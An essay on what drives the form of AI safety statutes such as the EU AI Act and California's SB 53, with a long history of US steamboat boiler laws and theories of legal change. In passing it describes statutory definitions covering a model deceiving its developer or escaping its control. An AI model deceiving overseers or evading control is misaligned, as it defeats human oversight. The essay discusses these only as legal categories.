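# What shapes AI safety legislation: technical knowledge, existing law and political bargaining

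## What the form of a safety statute is, and what can shape it

AI safety legislation aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, and nearly all of it is recent. The European Union signed its AI Act in June 2024, according to European Sources Online. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US statute on the safety of the most advanced models, in September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's client note *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

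The EU and California laws deal with similar dangers but are written quite differently. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a company that offers one of the most powerful models in Europe must evaluate the model, deal with the large-scale risks it finds and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Those duties are general, and people outside the company fill in much of the detail. The company may follow a code of practice until a European technical standard exists, and if it follows neither, it must show another adequate way of complying (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). California's law centres on the company's own safety plan. A large developer must write and publish one, and it faces a fine if it departs from the plan. The European code also has companies write a safety plan, so practice differs less than the legal texts do. Legislators in either place could have picked the other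 design. Expert knowledge at the time, existing law or a political deal might explain their choice.

### Frontier models and severe risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, able to write software, answer questions in biology and hold a conversation without separate training for each. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear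 weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's term, systemic risk, is looser. The European Commission explains it as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, and the AI Act's definition extends to fundamental rights and society as a whole.

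"Safety" is also used more broadly. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety matter, with SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet the safety standard in one of these documents but not the other.

The difference matters when counting laws. US state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144 AI laws, 67 of them on deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), who use MultiState's figures in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that the number of bills nearly doubled from the year before. Other trackers count different sets of bills and laws. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 AI laws for 2025,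 while Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which covers only bills likely to affect private companies directly, found 210 bills and 20 that passed. On any of these counts, general safety duties for frontier developers are rare. California and New York enacted them in 2025, and as of July 2026 Brennen expected only Illinois to join them that year. With so few cases, statistical comparisons across states reveal little about causes, and successive drafts of a single bill are often more informative.

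### Six points of form

Here, a statute's form means the choices its authors made on six points. SB 53 provides examples of most of them.

| Point of form | Example |
|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | SB 53's heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. |
| What triggers a duty | Discovery of a critical safety incident starts a 15-day clock for reporting it. |
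| What the duty requires | A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. |
| Who checks | Under the Illinois bill, outside auditors would examine developers every year. |
| What follows a breach | California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. |
| Which other laws give way | SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject passed since January 1, 2025. |

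These points affect one another. SB 53's fine of $1 million, for example, is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. But Curl and Rozenshtein, drawing on research into criminal deterrence, argue that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so the fine's deterrent effect depends on who would notice a breach. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. It only requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess its risks. Detection therefore depends on incident reports, a ban on materially false statements, and employees, whom the statute protects if they report a serious danger or a violation.

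Preemption, the last row of the table, is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it has become the most contested point in Washington. A federal ceiling overrides stricter state rules, while a federal floor allows them, so a few words in a federal bill can decide whether every state AI safety statute stays in force. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would bar new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. A November 2026 outline from Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, would instead let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

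Curl and Rozenshtein offer a different framework, meant for lawmakers who have not yet chosen a design. It covers why a law intervenes (six kinds of harm, from disinformation to security threats), how (seven design factors) and where (seven groups of actors, from chip designers to end users). Several of their factors correspond directly to parts of a statute's form. The choice between preventing harm and responding to it bears on the trigger, and the "least-cost avoider" principle, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, bears on coverage. They also warn that rules aimed far upstream, at chips or computing power, are blunter, because the same capability has good and bad uses that only context distinguishes. The framework helps in judging whether a design is sensible, but it can't establish why a legislature adopted it, since legislatures also choose designs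 for political reasons and sometimes arrive at good ones by accident.

### Statutes, regulations, codes and standards

The six choices need not all sit in one document, or have the same authors.

Legislatures write statutes. In the EU, the legislature consists of the Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament. They work from a proposal by the Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to signature.

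An executive agency writes a regulation, within limits that a statute sets. (The EU's AI Act is formally a "Regulation" but functions as a statute.) SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a narrow power of this sort, to designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated rules then complies with California's as well. The statute gives no agency power to change the definition of a frontier model. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definition every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which would have to amend the statute to change it.

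A code of practice sets out in more detail how to meet a statute's duties. Independent experts prepared the EU's code for general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office published the final version on July 10, 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. Companies may decline to sign the code, but the Act's duties still bind them.

Standards bodies, whose committees draw heavily on industry, write technical standards. A standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. California relies on standards more loosely. Its statute requires a large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards into its framework, but lets the developer choose which standards to use.

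Moving a choice from a statute to a code changes who can influence it. Legislators who can't agree on what a proper risk assessment involves can leave the question to experts and vote anyway. A vague clause may therefore reflect technical uncertainty or a disagreement that legislators postponed, and the wording alone rarely shows which.

### The three drivers

A driver is a cause of a statute's form. The three at issue are technical knowledge, coherence with existing law, and political bargaining.

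Technical knowledge covers what scientists and engineers know about how AI systems work, how they fail and how to test them. It includes the known gaps in that knowledge, since a legislature can hardly demand a test that nobody can perform. SB 53 treats a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident if the deception undermines the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, but exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exemption is difficult to explain without technical knowledge. Researchers deliberately provoke deception in tests to study it, and a drafter who didn't know that could easily have required developers to report successful safety tests.

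Coherence with existing law shapes a statute when drafters reuse definitions, procedures and doctrines that lawyers already use. According to Aspen Digital, legal definitions of AI almost always derive from one of four earlier texts: a US defence authorisation act, the OECD's definition, the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53's definition of an AI model closely follows the OECD wording. Its definition of catastrophic risk likewise uses established crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) instead of inventing new categories of machine misconduct. Legal historians would call this an internal cause because it comes from the law's own materials, and would class politics and new ideas from outside the law as external causes.

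Political bargaining is the trading of support, opposition and text among legislators, executives, companies and advocacy groups. It includes legislative procedure, which determines who can bargain and for how long. The choice of committee can shape a bill early, because a judiciary committee is likely to think first of liability and a commerce committee of agencies and disclosure. Members therefore guard their committees' jurisdiction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Deadlines also limit bargaining. In 2025 Colorado legislators introduced a late amendment to the state's AI law, but the session ended before they voted on it (IAPP, *US state AI legislation*, 2025).

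The threat of a veto can shape a bill even if the governor never vetoes it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the California legislature returned a year later with the milder SB 53. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes the same pattern across the states, where governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broad AI bills and lawmakers came back with narrower ones. Once legislators have learned what a governor will reject, they may leave it out of the first draft, in which case comparing drafts won't show the governor's influence.

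### Attributing a clause to a driver

The first step is to compare successive drafts to see which words changed, then use the legislature's records to date the changes. For SB 53, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official bill analysis, names three organisations as the bill's source (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project). It also dates a major set of amendments to September 5, 2025. The Senate gave its final approval on September 13, 2025, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). A clause that first appears in the September 5 text therefore had at most eight days of legislative scrutiny before the final vote, and letters or testimony from after September 5 can't have caused it.

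Letters and committee analyses then supply possible reasons, but these deserve some suspicion. The findings at the start of SB 53 credit an expert working group with "sound principles", but legislators wrote those findings and had good reason to present a negotiated text as expert advice. A specific recommendation followed by a matching change in the text is much better evidence.

The last question is whether the clause would look the same if one driver had been absent. Brennen's review of 2026 shows why timing alone can't answer it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that exempted, among other things, child safety and data-centre infrastructure. States then legislated heavily on both. Brennen thinks the order may have shaped what states passed, but that both topics would probably have attracted attention anyway. He found no simple pattern by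 party or by the federal broadband money that states stood to lose.

In a hypothetical case, a state senator introduces a bill in February that would require every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. By August the audit clause has been deleted, and any of four events would explain the deletion. In June, researchers told a committee that no agreed method exists for auditing safeguards against loss of control. In July, the committee's lawyers noted that state law allows only licensed accountants to sign a statutory audit, the governor's staff warned that he would veto any bill that included audits, and a trade association offered to drop its opposition if the clause was removed.

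The rest of the amendment helps to show which explanation fits best. If the gap in audit methods had been decisive, we would expect a later start date or a programme to develop methods, and some softening of other duties that depend on the same science. A sentence allowing other qualified auditors would have fixed the licensing problem, without deleting the whole duty. If the August draft also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which neither the researchers nor the lawyers had asked for, and the association then moved from "oppose" to "neutral" in its next letter, bargaining becomes the best explanation.

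If another state passed the same audit duty in the same year, with the same science available, that would count against the technical explanation. Illinois comes close to such a case, although its audits would begin only in 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the advocacy group Engine. The delay is ambiguous, because it gives auditors time to work out methods but also gives companies more time.

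Sometimes either of two drivers would have been enough to defeat a clause. If researchers had already persuaded the committee chair to oppose it, and the governor would have vetoed the bill anyway, the clause would still have failed with either driver removed. Applying the counterfactual test mechanically would then lead to the conclusion that neither mattered, when each was sufficient. Bargaining is also less likely to leave a written record. Experts publish reports and committee lawyers file analyses, but a governor's aide can threaten a veto by telephone. A lack of documents is therefore weaker evidence against bargaining than against the other two drivers.

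## Steamboat boilers, 1824–1871: expert drafting meets Congress

In the 1820s, steamboat boiler explosions began killing large numbers of passengers in the United States. The federal government paid scientists in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded, and they recommended a law. Congress passed a much vaguer one in 1838 and did not enact detailed boiler standards until 1852. Many of the reports and bills survive, along with the statutes, so we can see which parts of the experts' advice Congress used, though not always why.

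### The explosions and the experiments

A steamboat's boiler turned water into steam under pressure, and the steam drove the engine. In many boats, metal tubes called flues carried hot gas from the furnace through the water, and the water kept the metal cool. If the water fell too low, the bare flues overheated and weakened, and the boiler could burst. Boilers also burst because of poor iron or corrosion, or because someone had overloaded the safety valve, which was weighted to release steam above a chosen pressure.

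In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor and killed more than a third of the 34 people aboard, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. House members discussed banning high-pressure engines, but the proposal died because the session was nearly over and they had almost no information about boilers. In the same year the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gibbons v. Ogden* that Congress could regulate traffic on the country's waterways. From then on Congress had the legal power to act, but it knew very little about the problem. Several states later passed steamboat laws, but these applied only to travel within each state.

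The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and manufacturers, supplied much of the missing knowledge. In 1827 it had offered a silver medal for a safer boiler, but nobody won it. In 1830, after an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps 60 people at Memphis, Congress told Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham to investigate. Steamboat owners refused to help the two men he hired. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Institute had formed a committee on the subject, and he offered to pay for its experiments. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache estimated that they would cost about $1,500. According to *Invention & Technology*, the federal government had never before funded private research.

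Bache supervised two groups. One built a small glass boiler, in which the experimenters could watch the water, and a larger iron one. The group found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further. A reputable engineer had argued that the added water would instantly turn into explosive steam. At an abandoned quarry, the group also made a boiler explode by raising the pressure gradually, although steamboat men in the West believed that only a sudden rise could burst one.

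The group also tested a safety device that French law required, a piece of alloy meant to melt and give warning when the boiler got too hot. Steam pressure forced some of the metals out of the alloy, which made it less reliable. Bache suggested enclosing it in a metal tube. Meanwhile the second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built machines to measure the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures. The work took almost seven years.

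### What Congress took from the Institute

The Institute sent Congress reports on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837. R. John Brockmann's book *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports* covers these reports and compares four attempts at legislation. According to Brockmann, the Institute's scientists also drafted an effective bill, but it lost a key segment in the Senate. As a result, he writes, Congress passed the wrong law.

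Brockmann's *Introduction* describes "a sloppy X" through lines 7 to 12 of the seventh section in the draft of S. 1, the bill before the Senate in January 1838. The X is good evidence that someone removed the passage, but it doesn't show why. Boat owners might have objected to the passage, a senator might have thought it exceeded the proper role of government, or the committee might have wanted a simpler bill. The second explanation is at least plausible, because Daniel Webster, who sat on the committee, quoted a fellow member of Congress who thought the government should attend to its own business and leave the people to theirs. The senators also had little time. Brockmann's *Steamboat Politics and Steamboat Society* notes that the committee's members were dealing that winter with a banking crisis, a war in Florida, trouble on the Canadian border and a bitter debate over slavery.

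The finished statute shows more clearly what was lost. The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on July 7, 1838. In Invention & Technology's summary, the Institute's recommendations fell into three groups, which the Act treated very differently.

| The Institute's recommendations | The 1838 Act |
|---|---|
| A system for inspecting and certifying boilers | An inspection every six months, after which the inspector gave an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use" |
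| Minimum standards for safety devices, operation and crews | An order to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, and a "competent number" of skilful engineers, with no examination |
| Penalties for violations and improper operation | A $500 fine for running without a licence, and up to ten years' hard labour for negligence that killed someone |

The Act set no maximum steam pressure and no rules for boiler materials. It also omitted the hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills a boiler with water and raises the pressure above what the boiler will face in use. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks during the test without exploding.

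The legal provisions were much more exact, because Congress could take them from existing practice. Customs officers already licensed vessels, so the Act required owners to give those officers the inspection certificates. Federal district judges appointed the inspectors. Informers could collect half of a fine, and if a boiler burst, a court would presume negligence until the owner proved otherwise. These provisions let Congress regulate steamboats without creating an agency.

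Congress did include some technical detail. Ships at sea and on the large lakes had to carry two or three boats, depending on tonnage, each with room for at least 20 people. All steamboats had to steer with iron rods or chains instead of ropes. Legislators who could write those rules could also have written a boiler test, so a lack of drafting ability doesn't explain why they left it out.

The Senate passed its bill in January, but the House delayed. On April 25 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and the House acted within weeks. The Senate Committee on Commerce put the deaths at 120 in a March 1840 report, but *Invention & Technology*'s estimate of more than 300 people aboard, with 117 survivors, implies over 180. The disaster explains the timing of the Act fairly well, but it can't explain why the Act omitted the test if the Senate's bill had already left it out.

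### Vague rules or weak inspection?

Steamboats went on killing people. The Senate committee counted about 200 deaths in the year before its report, which was more than the earlier average. Its table of all the accidents it could trace listed 1,921 deaths, 886 of them from explosions and collapsed boilers. (The publisher's figure for Brockmann's book, more than 2,000 killed by exploding engines by 1838, is much higher, and may include other kinds of accident.)

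Brockmann's explanation is that the Act lacked the right technical content, and the committee's report partly supports him. Inspectors could not see defects such as weakened iron around the rivet holes, and the committee thought the hydrostatic test was the only practical way to find them. The law did not require the test, so inspectors seldom used it. The committee also praised France, where the rules were the most detailed of any country and accidents were rare. But the committee gave no French accident figures, and French boats ran on different rivers. France also required the alloy device that the Institute had found unreliable, so its good record doesn't show that every detail of its rules was sound.

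Invention & Technology instead blames weak enforcement, because the Act offered almost no way to stop a boat that failed its inspection. The statutory text supports this. It required an owner to obtain and deliver a certificate, but did not expressly require a favourable one. The owner also paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had issued certificates without boarding the vessel, on the master's word that all was well. The law did not punish them for this or provide for their removal.

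The strongest evidence for the enforcement explanation comes from the burning of the *Lexington* in Long Island Sound in January 1840, which killed about 150 people. The committee printed testimony from Stephen Manchester, the boat's pilot and one of four survivors, with its report. He was turning the boat towards the shore, about four miles away, when the steering rope gave way. The 1838 Act had by then required rods or chains instead of rope for more than a year, but Manchester, a steamboat pilot for five years, said he had never seen a boat steered wholly with them.

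This rule was specific, any inspector could check it by looking, and it carried a $300 penalty, yet shipowners apparently ignored it. Chains might not have saved the *Lexington*, since Manchester also said the smoke would have driven him from the wheel. The rule may also have been impractical, since the committee's own 1840 proposal allowed rope for the part that passed around the wheel. Still, if owners could ignore a plain rule about ropes, they might have ignored a boiler test too.

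I don't think the two explanations are really rivals, though, because the wording of a standard affects how easily anyone can enforce it.

A required pressure test would have helped honest inspectors find defects. It would also have made dishonest inspectors easier to catch, because witnesses can contradict a certificate that says a boiler withstood a particular pressure on a particular day, while it is hard to prove that an inspector lied when he gave his opinion that a boiler was sound. The test would have done little, however, without a penalty for false certificates.

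One of the Act's few operating rules, which required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, may have been harmful. The committee warned that releasing steam without pumping in more water could lower the water below the flues and cause the kind of explosion the rule was meant to prevent. But the committee's own science was doubtful, since it believed that spray thrown into overheated steam would instantly become more steam, which resembles the theory that the Institute's experiments had contradicted. Four years after the Institute's first report, senators who wanted stricter rules had not fully absorbed its results.

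The committee's 21 proposals covered both the rules and their enforcement. Inspectors would test each boiler twice a year at three times its permitted pressure. They would also examine and license engineers, and would face punishment for false certificates. Owners would pay the customs collector, who would pay the inspectors. Crews would have to display the pressure and water level where passengers could see them because, the committee wrote, "It is always useless to impose penalties without some means of detecting delinquency."

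The committee also explained why the statute itself should spell out the inspectors' duties in such detail. Few towns had competent inspectors, and the country seemed too large for a central board to supervise them, so detailed legislation would have to substitute for expert administration.

### The Acts of 1852 and 1871

Congress did not adopt the committee's plan. In 1843 it ordered another set of experiments and asked the examiners whether hydrostatic pressure was the best way to test boilers. Some legislators may have had real doubts about the test, though asking for more research is also a convenient way to postpone a decision. In January 1844 two members introduced *A Bill To amend an act*, which would have set qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats. A House committee reported a bill on inspections in 1848.

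On July 28, 1852, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River after racing another steamboat, and at least 70 people died. It carried about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats, but the 1838 Act's lifeboat rule covered only ships at sea and on the large lakes. Congress passed a new Steamboat Act 33 days later. As with the *Moselle*, the disaster helps explain the law's timing more than its contents. The law's best-known rules covered boilers and engineers, and the Senate committee had proposed similar ones 12 years earlier.

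The 1852 Act required hydrostatic tests and limited boilers to listed materials. It set out how inspectors should check safety valves and other devices, and it forbade crews to obstruct the valves or exceed the pressure on the boat's certificate. Pilots and engineers needed federal licences for the first time, and had to show they were competent before they could get one. The Act also created a new bureaucracy, the Steam Boat Inspection Service, according to Bernhardt (2008) in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*. Congress changed the technical rules and the inspection system together, so we can't tell from any improvement after 1852 which change mattered more.

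Scientific support did not guarantee that a rule would work in practice. Bernhardt studies the Evans safety guard, a patented device that the Treasury Department introduced under the new system. Practical steamboat engineers resisted the device and had defeated it by the early 1860s. The Institute's scientists had needed to persuade Congress, but the Treasury also needed the engineers' cooperation.

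The *Sultana* disaster showed the limits of the 1852 system. On April 27, 1865, the boat's boilers exploded near Memphis. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, far more than it was built to hold, and most were Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the death toll vary, but it probably exceeded 1,700. Before the voyage, a boilermaker had wanted to make extensive repairs but gave in to pressure for a quick patch. Detailed rules on boilers were already in force, so the *Sultana* is better evidence of weak enforcement than any accident before 1852. The case was unusual, however, because corruption in wartime army transport contributed to the overcrowding.

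Congress passed the Act of February 28, 1871 almost six years after the disaster, so the disaster can't have been the only cause. The new law authorized a central federal service to make safety rules, inspect vessels and investigate accidents. Inspectors had to meet uniform qualifications and could limit the number of passengers on each boat. The law also extended licensing to captains and chief mates. Congress now accepted the kind of national supervision that the Senate committee had dismissed as impractical in 1840. The Coast Guard later took over the service's work.

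### A parallel with California's SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left important technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models. One argument is that if the 1838 Act failed because Congress left the details of inspection to others, SB 1047 risked failing in the same way, and its drafters should have written more specific rules and set up stronger central oversight.

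The comparison is weaker than it looks. In 1838 Congress left the details to individual inspectors in each port, with nobody to write common rules or correct a bad inspector. SB 1047 would have given the task to bodies with statewide authority. In that respect it was closer to the 1871 Act, which also relied on a central body to make rules and is the success story in the same argument.

The choice of cases also strongly affects what a writer recommends. Britain's highly specific Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited the vehicle to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the Act also restricted much lighter motor cars until 1896. A writer who starts from this case will recommend flexibility rather than the detail that the steamboat case supports. To find out which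 advice is better, we would need a broader sample that included vague laws that worked and detailed laws that failed, not only famous failures.

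## How historians explain legal change, and what that predicts for a young field

Legal historians disagree about whether legal rules come mainly from earlier rules or from the economy, politics and beliefs of their time. The dispute is relevant to AI safety statutes because pressure to be consistent with existing law comes from inside the legal system, while political bargaining comes from outside it. Technical knowledge is harder to classify as either an inside or an outside influence.

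### The box of law

In *J. Willard Hurst and the Common Law Tradition in American Legal Historiography* (1975), Robert Gordon drew "law" as a box with one arrow going in and another coming out. The box contains whatever looks distinctively legal, such as courts, doctrines and procedural motions. Politics, the economy, religion and the rest of social life are outside it. The arrow going in (the input) represents society's influence on law, and the arrow coming out (the output) represents law's effects on society.

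Gordon called the model crude, but it sets out the range of possible theories well. In theories at one end, law takes its shape almost entirely from sources inside the box, so it is as autonomous as it looks. In theories at the other end, the box is empty because outside forces produced everything that seems distinctively legal.

An internal historian stays within law as far as possible, using legal sources to explain legal matters such as a change in a court's jurisdiction. An external historian studies how law interacts with the wider society, and usually wants to draw conclusions about law's social effects. Neither approach commits the historian to a theory of causes. Someone could write an internal history of the definition of a frontier model, following it from bill to bill, and still believe that lobbying mattered. The history becomes a claim about causes only when the historian says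 that the legal materials are enough to explain the result.

Gordon took the terms "internal" and "external" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. An internal history of science explains a theory by earlier theories and experiments, while an external history explains it by the institutions and culture around the scientists. Gordon preferred "external" to "social" because it also covers intellectual and cultural history. A philosophical movement that changes what legislators want is therefore an external cause, even if it brings no money or votes.

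Gordon thought that until shortly before he wrote, nearly all American legal history had been internal, because law professors wrote it to serve judges and practising lawyers. James Barr Ames of Harvard, for example, disliked the rule that a creditor who agrees to accept part of a debt can still sue for the rest. He blamed it on a misunderstood remark by the judge Edward Coke and pointed to an overlooked case in which Coke had said the opposite. The misunderstanding may well explain how the rule began, but not why Britain's highest court still followed it in 1884, almost three centuries later.

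### How much is in the box?

Gordon illustrates what internal history misses with the fellow-servant rule, which prevented a worker hurt by a colleague's carelessness from suing their employer. A historian who looked only for the rule's legal precursors would learn a lot about the old law of master and servant but nothing about nineteenth-century industry. Most of the rival theories address this rule, so it is convenient for comparing them.

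Lawrence Friedman came closest to explaining law entirely by social forces outside it. His *History of American Law* (1973), which Gordon quotes, described law as "a mirror of society" and the legal system as a machine run by whoever holds the controls. On this view, the fellow-servant rule spread with the railways and factories because it kept the cost of accidents off new industries. Friedman and Jack Ladinsky explained the rule's decline in the same way in 1967. As accidents multiplied, courts and legislatures added exceptions, until lawsuits became expensive and unpredictable for employers too. From about 1910, the states replaced the rule with workers' compensation, a form of insurance.

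This is a good argument because it explains both the rise and the fall of the rule, while a list of legal ancestors explains neither. But the English case that started the rule, *Priestley v. Fowler* (1837), was about a butcher's overloaded van, which is not what we would expect if big industry had brought about the rule. The mirror theory is also hard to refute, because whichever group wins, a historian can say afterwards that the law reflected its power. Friedman did allow for some autonomy, since he accepted that lawyers can change purely technical rules with little effect on anyone else.

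Roscoe Pound, a dean of Harvard Law School, argued that a "taught legal tradition" led judges to similar results across generations and regions, whatever their class. In reply to historians who explained decisions by economic interest, he showed that judges from the same background had disagreed on the same question, and that big business had sometimes lost. Gordon found the debate unproductive because both sides treated appeal court decisions as a fair measure of how law responds to economic interests, and had too few cases to prove anything. For the study of statutes, Pound's claim about judges matters less than his main concession, that economic and political conditions produce legislation. He insisted only that judges then fit it into the tradition.

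James Willard Hurst paid more attention to law's effects on society. His book *The Growth of American Law* (1950) covered constitutional conventions, chief executives, agencies and the bar as well as courts, and asked how well each had served society. He thought that much change happens by "drift", without anyone considering the consequences. His best-known example, from a 1964 book, is Wisconsin's lumber industry. Lawmakers helped companies cut the forests quickly and gave little thought to what would happen when the trees ran out. Hurst's work is a useful warning to anyone comparing drafts of a bill that some clauses are there only because nobody thought about them.

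Morton Horwitz offered a more political version of the external theory in *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977). He argued that judges had deliberately reshaped private law to promote economic growth, in effect subsidising business through the courts instead of through taxes. One of his examples was the mill acts, old statutes that let a mill owner flood a neighbour's land in return for compensation. Courts extended them to new factories, so neighbours bore part of the cost of industrial growth without any legislature having to vote for a subsidy.

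Horwitz also argued that eighteenth-century courts checked whether bargains were fair, and that market-minded judges stopped doing so after about 1800. A. W. B. Simpson, an English legal historian, replied in 1979 that Horwitz had the dates wrong, having found much of the supposedly new contract law in older cases. A group can't have created a doctrine that is older than its interest in it, though its influence may explain why the doctrine survived.

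### Borrowing and its limits

Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, thought that law changes mostly by borrowing. Borrowed rules are usually called legal transplants. Lawyers need authority for what they propose, and a rule already in force somewhere has authority that a newly invented one lacks. When the highest court of Massachusetts adopted the fellow-servant rule in 1842, it relied on the English butcher's case and a recent South Carolina decision. Watson's best evidence against the mirror theory was that both Roman and English law kept, for centuries, rules that harmed the elites who had the power to change them.

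Turkey is the standard example of a large transplant. In 1926 it adopted a civil code taken largely from Switzerland's, although the two societies had so little in common that the same text could hardly mirror both. But the decision to borrow was political, because Turkey's government wanted to modernise the country along European lines. So politics may explain why a country borrowed at all, while lawyers' habits and training may explain which text it borrowed.

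Borrowing also complicates any comparison between countries. In *Comparative legal history*, Matthew Dyson draws on the comparative lawyer James Gordley to warn that a rule shared by several jurisdictions may not come from a shared need, that its spread doesn't prove its merit, and that the circumstances of one time and place can't explain a rule that has flourished in several. Dyson also recommends asking why a change happened when it did rather than five years earlier or fifty years later.

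Dyson's *Legal history* lists path dependence, the way a legal system's own past limits it, among the methods of legal change. Once officials know a procedure, courts have interpreted it and companies have trained staff to follow it, switching takes effort, so a different procedure has to be much better to be worth adopting. Congress's use of customs officers in the Steamboat Act of 1838 fits this pattern. People may therefore knowingly keep an inferior rule, without the inattention that Hurst described. The theory also allows for sudden change when a better alternative becomes easy to adopt or a crisis makes the old procedure worthless.

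### Law as part of society

All of these theories treat law and society as separate and concern how strongly one acts on the other. Gordon came to doubt that the two are separate. In *Critical Legal Histories* (1984), he criticised what he called evolutionary functionalism, the assumption that societies modernise along a typical path and that law adapts to serve them. In a 2012 reply to commentators, *Critical Legal Histories Revisited*, he again argued that society is itself partly made of legal elements and that law is too indeterminate to have regular, predictable effects.

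The Massachusetts decision illustrates the argument. The court reasoned that a railway worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job in return for his wages. According to the mirror theory, employers' interests produced the rule. But those interests themselves depended on law, because an employer is someone with rights under a contract, and often a company that exists only because a legislature chartered it. The same body of law could also have supported the opposite result, since courts ordinarily held employers liable when their workers injured strangers.

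*Of Mandarins, Legal Consciousness, and the Cultural Turn in US Legal History*, an article on the influence of Gordon's essay, found that his claim that law helps constitute society had become a working assumption among legal historians. But Christopher Tomlins objected that this kind of history weakens causal explanation. If law and society are parts of the same thing, it is hard to say that either caused the other.

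Keeping track of dates removes much of the difficulty. A law enacted in 2025 can't have affected the bargaining that produced it, but it can create the groups that bargain over an amendment in 2028. If Illinois makes developers hire outside auditors, for example, some firms will come to depend on selling audits and have a reason to defend the requirement. Large developers will employ people to run their safety frameworks, and those people will have views on how the law should change. Gordon's objection is therefore weaker for the first AI safety statutes than for later ones. It still applies to some extent, because company law and trade secret law shaped AI developers long before anyone wrote a safety statute for them.

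### MacDonagh's model and British boilers

Historians of Victorian Britain had a parallel argument about why the government began to regulate so much. Oliver MacDonagh (1958), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, proposed a general model, which he had worked out from the laws on emigrant ships. It has five main steps:

1. Someone exposes a serious evil, such as deaths on overcrowded ships. The public demands action, and Parliament passes an Act forbidding the practice.
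2. The Act does little, because Parliament has given nobody the job of enforcing it. The government then appoints inspectors. For emigrant ships it did so in the early 1830s.
3. The inspectors learn how shipowners evade the Act and which of its provisions are unworkable. They report this and ask for more powers.
4. Parliament passes a stronger Act based largely on their reports, often with a central office to supervise the inspectors.
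5. Officials conclude that no single Act will ever solve the problem. They begin to revise the rules continually and obtain the discretion to write some of them themselves.

Summarizing the model, Heesom (1981), in *The Coal Mines Act of 1842, Social Reform, and Social Control*, calls the process "self-generating". A scandal starts it, but it can then continue without a new scandal or a political philosophy. In Gordon's terms, the first Act has an external cause and the later Acts have increasingly internal ones, although the insiders here are inspectors rather than judges. This difference matters because inspectors try to stop harm before it happens, while the common law, in a remark by the legal scholar John Willis that MacDonagh quotes, "waits for you to commit the sin and then pounces".

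Henry Parris (1960), in a reply also called *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, objected that MacDonagh was "blind to the unconscious influence of ideas". The followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had argued for inspection and central administration, and Parris thought they had influenced officials who never mentioned Bentham. Parris's crucial case was the three people who suggested emigration officers between 1831 and 1833. They could have picked up the idea of a government inspector from other reformers without having read Bentham. This is a fair point, but an influence that leaves no trace in the records is very hard to prove. Parris did agree with MacDonagh that inspectors played a leading part in later legislation.

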